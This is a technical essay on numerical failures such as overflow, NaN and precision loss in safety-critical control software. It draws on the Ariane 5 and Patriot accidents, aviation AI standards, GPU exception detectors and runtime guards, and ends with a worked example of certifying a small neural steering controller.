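On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the accident to a single number conversion. The rocket had two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. Each unit converted a 64-bit floating-point number, related to horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit signed integer. The number exceeded 32,767, the largest value such an integer can hold,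 and the conversion raised an exception. The failure then unfolded as follows:

1. The standby unit shut down, because its specification required this after any exception.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data.
4. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

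The engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an exception and protected four of them. They believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the other three in range, so they left those unprotected, partly to limit the processor's workload. They were right about Ariane 4, which used the same software, but horizontal velocity built up five times faster on Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and no test of the unit used that trajectory.

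The conversion belonged to a function that had no purpose after lift-off. If the software had clipped the number to 32,767 and continued, the flight would probably have been unaffected. The Board concluded that shutting down the processor was the fatal decision. A shutdown makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the standby unit can take over, but a design error affects both units. The Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data, and that engineers check every variable's range and every hidden assumption about values.

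### Patriot: a value that lost precision

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air defence battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the battery's software in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The system counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds in 24-bit registers. One tenth has no exact binary form. GAO's figures imply an error of about 9.5 × 10^-8 seconds per count, the result of truncating 0.1 after 23 binary places.

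The system used the time to predict where its radar should look for the missile next, so the search area drifted as the clock error grew:

| Hours in operation | Clock error | Shift of the search area |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

After about 20 hours, the radar looked in the wrong place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

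Ariane 5 failed because a value went out of range, whereas Patriot failed because its calculation lost precision. Every number in the Patriot calculation was finite and in range, so proving the numbers finite would not have revealed the error. A bound on accuracy would have revealed it, but only if the bound accounted for operating time. The designers had expected the battery to stay in one place for only a few hours.

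Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing the drift. The Army warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

Neither accident involved a neural network. Manino and colleagues cite both as reasons to verify neural network code, but they do not show how often neural network overflow causes harm. The overflows in T5 and Gemma 4 described earlier spoiled the models' output but did not injure anyone. The case for protecting neural controllers therefore rests on how the arithmetic works and on accidents in conventional software. A lack of reported accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because an overflow may leave no trace.

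### What a numerical failure does in a control loop

A controller reads its sensors, computes a command, moves the machine and reads the sensors again, often many times a second. One bad value can therefore affect every later step. Suppose a controller smooths a reading x with the rule

new s = 0.9s + 0.1x.

If x is NaN once, s becomes NaN and stays NaN, even after the sensor recovers.

A NaN can also turn into an extreme but valid command. Programs often clip a command to its permitted range, for example by computing min(max(u, −1), 1). *Design and Evaluation of GPU-FPX* (Li, Laguna and colleagues, 2023) explains that NVIDIA's GPUs follow the 2008 version of IEEE 754, which does not require minimum and maximum functions to return NaN when an input is NaN. If max(NaN, −1) returns −1, clipping turns a NaN steering command into −1, a full turn to one side.

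In other cases the output freezes. Allred, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FlowFPX*, injected NaNs into a program that solves differential equations. The program reported the NaN and printed a message that it would exit, but then entered an infinite loop. Its inner loop ran only while one number was less than another, and that comparison is always false when either number is NaN. The inner loop therefore never ran, and the outer loop could not end without it. This was harmless because the program was already meant to stop. A controller caught in such a loop would send no new commands, and the motor might keep following the last one.

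Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, describes how underflow in a controller with coarse number formats can create a "dead zone" around its target. Inside this zone, the controller no longer has proper control over the system, which may never converge.

For example, a system might drift away from its target by 10 percent per step, while the controller subtracts 0.6 times the measured distance. With exact measurements, the distance would halve at every step. But if the sensor rounds to the nearest 0.1, it reports a distance of 0.04 as 0, and the controller does nothing. The distance grows to 0.044, then 0.0484, then 0.0532. The sensor now reports 0.1, and the correction of 0.06 takes the system past the target, to −0.0014. The system then drifts away for 38 steps before the controller reacts again.

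Engineers often use a Lyapunov function to prove that a controller is stable. The function assigns each state a positive number that must keep decreasing. Such a proof fails inside the dead zone, where the controller may not respond. Manino proposes requiring the decrease only outside the zone and including the rounding of the sensor, the network and the motor in the proof. This would show that the system keeps approaching the zone, but engineers would need a separate argument to show that its behaviour there is acceptable.

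### What rules and guidance ask for

In aviation, conventional software follows DO-178C, while the rules for machine learning are still in draft. Under DO-178C, engineers trace source code back to requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) points out that they cannot do this directly for a design learned from data.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, are writing ARP6983/ED-324 to fill this gap. In August 2025 they planned to publish it in June 2026, but in December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

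The August 2025 draft had a narrow scope:

- It covered only supervised learning that ends before deployment. The committee left reinforcement learning, a common way to train controllers, for a later issue.
- It stopped at assurance level C. Levels A and B, for software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, were out of scope.

The committee's presentation of that draft describes its scope, process and schedule but does not discuss arithmetic. According to the presentation, the standard treats supporting hardware, including graphics processors, as "random hardware". This is reasonable for components that wear out or bits that flip, but overflow is repeatable. Two processors that run the same network on the same input can therefore both fail, as both Ariane units did.

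EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the specifications and the third issue of its machine learning guidance as proposals.

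The most relevant requirement is broad. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, by Valot, Fabre and colleagues, both EASA's guidance and ED-324 set high-level objectives to confirm that a model does its intended job and keeps its trained performance in the target environment. Differences in floating-point arithmetic matter for these objectives, but a network could keep its average performance and still overflow on a rare input. An applicant who wants to rule that out needs a separate claim that every value is finite, with its own evidence.

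Carmakers have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles.

### Checking inputs and outputs

Run-time protection starts by checking the assumptions of the certificate. If the proof assumes that a speed lies between 0 and 2 metres per second, the program should check that the speed reading is in this range before it runs the network. This check cannot detect a wrong reading that falls within the range.

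The program should then check the network's output before clipping it or converting it to an integer. Clipping can turn a NaN into an ordinary number, as in the steering example, and integer types cannot represent NaN.

Both checks must also catch NaN, which makes every comparison false, as explained earlier. This C code looks correct but lets NaN through:

```
if (u < -1 || u > 1) u = fallback();
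```

The correct version states what is acceptable and rejects everything else:

```
if (!(u >= -1 && u <= 1)) u = fallback();
```

Reversing a comparison does not help if the program then stores the value instead of rejecting it. Allred and colleagues show this with a function that searches a list for its largest number and replaces the current maximum whenever the next number is not less than or equal to it. Given the list 1, 5, NaN, 4, the function replaces 5 with NaN and then NaN with 4, because any less-than-or-equal comparison with NaN is false. It returns 4, losing both the NaN and the true maximum.

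A compiler can also undo a correct guard. The "fast-math" options in common C compilers let the compiler assume that NaN never occurs, so it may simplify the second version into the first. An engineer should compile the guard without these options and test it with an actual NaN.

Checks at the end of the network can miss an overflow that an earlier layer turned into zeros, so some tools check every layer. BOINC AI hosts documentation for a tool that tests the inputs, outputs and weights of each part of a PyTorch model for infinity and NaN. In its example, values in one layer of a multilingual T5 model trained partly in float16 reached 62,700. The next layer, dropout, sets some values to zero and scales up the rest, which pushed the result past float16's maximum of 65,504. The tool stops the program when it finds an infinity. This helps during development, but in flight it would repeat Ariane's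 mistake of shutting down after an overflow.

### Hardware flags and GPU detectors

Ordinary processors record overflow and other exceptions in status flags. By default the program then continues, but according to IBM's *Detecting and trapping floating-point exceptions*, it can also enable a trap, which interrupts the calculation and runs a handler.

NVIDIA says its GPUs support no such traps and have no status flag for overflow or underflow. Miao, Laguna and Rubio-González (2025), however, explain in *FloatGuard* that AMD's GPUs have both exception registers and traps, although traps are off by default and the settings reset whenever a new kernel (a GPU program) starts. A kernel cannot resume after a trap, so their tool runs a program until it hits an exception, records the location, switches off detection there and runs the program again. It found exceptions in 9 of 56 benchmark programs.

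For NVIDIA's GPUs, Li, Laguna and colleagues built GPU-FPX, which adds the missing checks in software. It works on compiled programs, so it does not need the source code:

1. When a kernel starts, GPU-FPX inserts a check after each supported floating-point instruction.
2. The check examines the result for infinity, NaN, a subnormal number or a division by zero.
3. A table on the GPU records each combination of location, exception type and number format.
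4. The GPU reports a combination to the main processor only the first time it occurs, which saves time.

The researchers ran GPU-FPX on 151 scientific and machine learning programs, using the inputs supplied with the programs. They report meaningful exceptions in 26, and their table lists infinities, NaNs or divisions by zero in 12 of these.

They also found that fast-math options can create exceptions. In a simulation called myocyte, one line normally produced a subnormal number. With fast-math, the GPU flushed it to zero, and the next line produced an infinity.

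GPU-FPX is too slow for most real-time controllers. It slowed just over 60 percent of the programs by less than a factor of ten, and the rest by more. Checking each kernel only once in every 64 calls reduces the slowdown, but it missed some serious exceptions in 3 of the 12 programs. The 2023 version covers only float32 and float64, so it could not have detected the float16 overflows in T5 and Gemma 4.

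Other tools test the libraries a network relies on. Rathnasuriya and colleagues built one that feeds unusual floating-point inputs to mathematical functions on GPUs. It found 226 bugs across 186 functions in four libraries, and developers confirmed 60 of them.

### Switching to a fallback

After a failed check, the program needs another way to produce a result. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) gives a simple example from numerical software. Its method imitates float64 matrix multiplication on faster, less precise hardware, but it cannot handle infinity or NaN. The program therefore scans both matrices first and switches to ordinary float64 multiplication if it finds either value.

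The fallback works because it does not depend on the assumption that failed. Ariane's standby unit lacked this independence because it ran the same software on nearly the same data. A second copy of a neural network would have the same weakness. A controller's fallback should be a simpler program, such as a fixed rule that slows the machine down, and should not use the rejected sensor reading.

A guard that triggers too easily can also make a system unusable by switching too often. If a controller runs 50 times a second and one check in a million fails without good reason, the guard will switch about four times a day. Some of the infinities a guard catches are harmless, as noted earlier.

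An engineer can compare the two costs. If p is the probability that a flagged value would cause harm, switching is worthwhile when

p × (cost of the harm) > cost of switching.

Suppose a wrong command would do 100 times as much harm as a safe stop. Stopping is then worthwhile if the probability that the command is wrong exceeds 1 percent. On Ariane 5, the shutdown ended the mission, although the flagged value could do almost no harm because nothing needed it. The Patriot system kept operating with a wrong result that a restart of about a minute would have corrected. The right response therefore depends on whether the machine can reach a safe state. A warehouse vehicle can usually do so by stopping, but a rocket in flight cannot.

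### The evidence for one small controller

One example is a small network that steers a warehouse vehicle along a painted line. It has four inputs (distance from the line, heading, speed and the curve of the line), two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units, and one output. The program scales each input to lie between −1 and 1 and clips the output to the same range, where −1 and 1 are full turns in opposite directions. The magnitudes of each unit's weights add up to at most 6, and every bias is between −1 and 1.

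Interval analysis limits the magnitudes of the values as follows:

- first layer: 6 × 1 + 1 = 7;
- second layer: 6 × 7 + 1 = 43;
- output before clipping: 6 × 43 + 1 = 259.

These values fit easily within float16's range, even with rounding. But applying the earlier worst-case error formula to each layer bounds the deviation at about 5 in float16, which is useless for a command between −1 and 1. In float32, the bound is about 0.0006, so the engineer chooses float32 for its precision.

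The steering motor accepts only whole numbers from −127 to 127, so it rounds any command smaller in magnitude than about 0.004 to 0. This threshold is more than six times the largest rounding error in the network, and it creates a dead zone that the network's certificate does not cover.

| Item | Evidence | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed ranges | Sensor data sheets, the vehicle's top speed and the sharpest curve on the route | Later changes to the vehicle or route, and readings that are in range but wrong |
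| Format | Float32, with subnormals kept | Rounding in the sensors and the steering motor |
| Bound | No value above 260, and a deviation of at most 0.0006 | Whether the exact network steers well |
| Code check | C code with a fixed order of addition, compiled without fast-math and verified layer by layer | Faults in the compiler or the software verifier |
| Monitor | Checks on the input ranges, the unclipped output and the time since the last command | Wrong commands that are in range and on time |
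| Fallback | A separate program that holds the last accepted steering angle and brakes | Places where stopping is dangerous, or where holding the angle leads into an obstacle |

The bound also gives the monitor a threshold. The unclipped output should never exceed 260 in magnitude, so a larger value means that an assumption, the code or the hardware has failed. For example, one flipped bit in memory can turn a float32 weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. The proof assumes the original weights, so it does not cover this error. The output check will often detect the error, but not if ReLU turns the resulting value into 0.

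The ranges need the same attention as the code. If the company later fits a faster motor, the speed may exceed the certified range, as horizontal velocity did on Ariane 5. The monitor would then stop the vehicle repeatedly. This is safer than steering with an invalid certificate, but the vehicle would be useless until an engineer repeated the analysis.

The monitor and fallback also need their own tests, because they may never run in normal operation. Allred and colleagues' tool can inject a NaN at a random point, record the location and replay the fault later. An engineer could test the vehicle this way, first in simulation and then on an empty floor, and check that each injected fault either has no effect on the steering or stops the vehicle.
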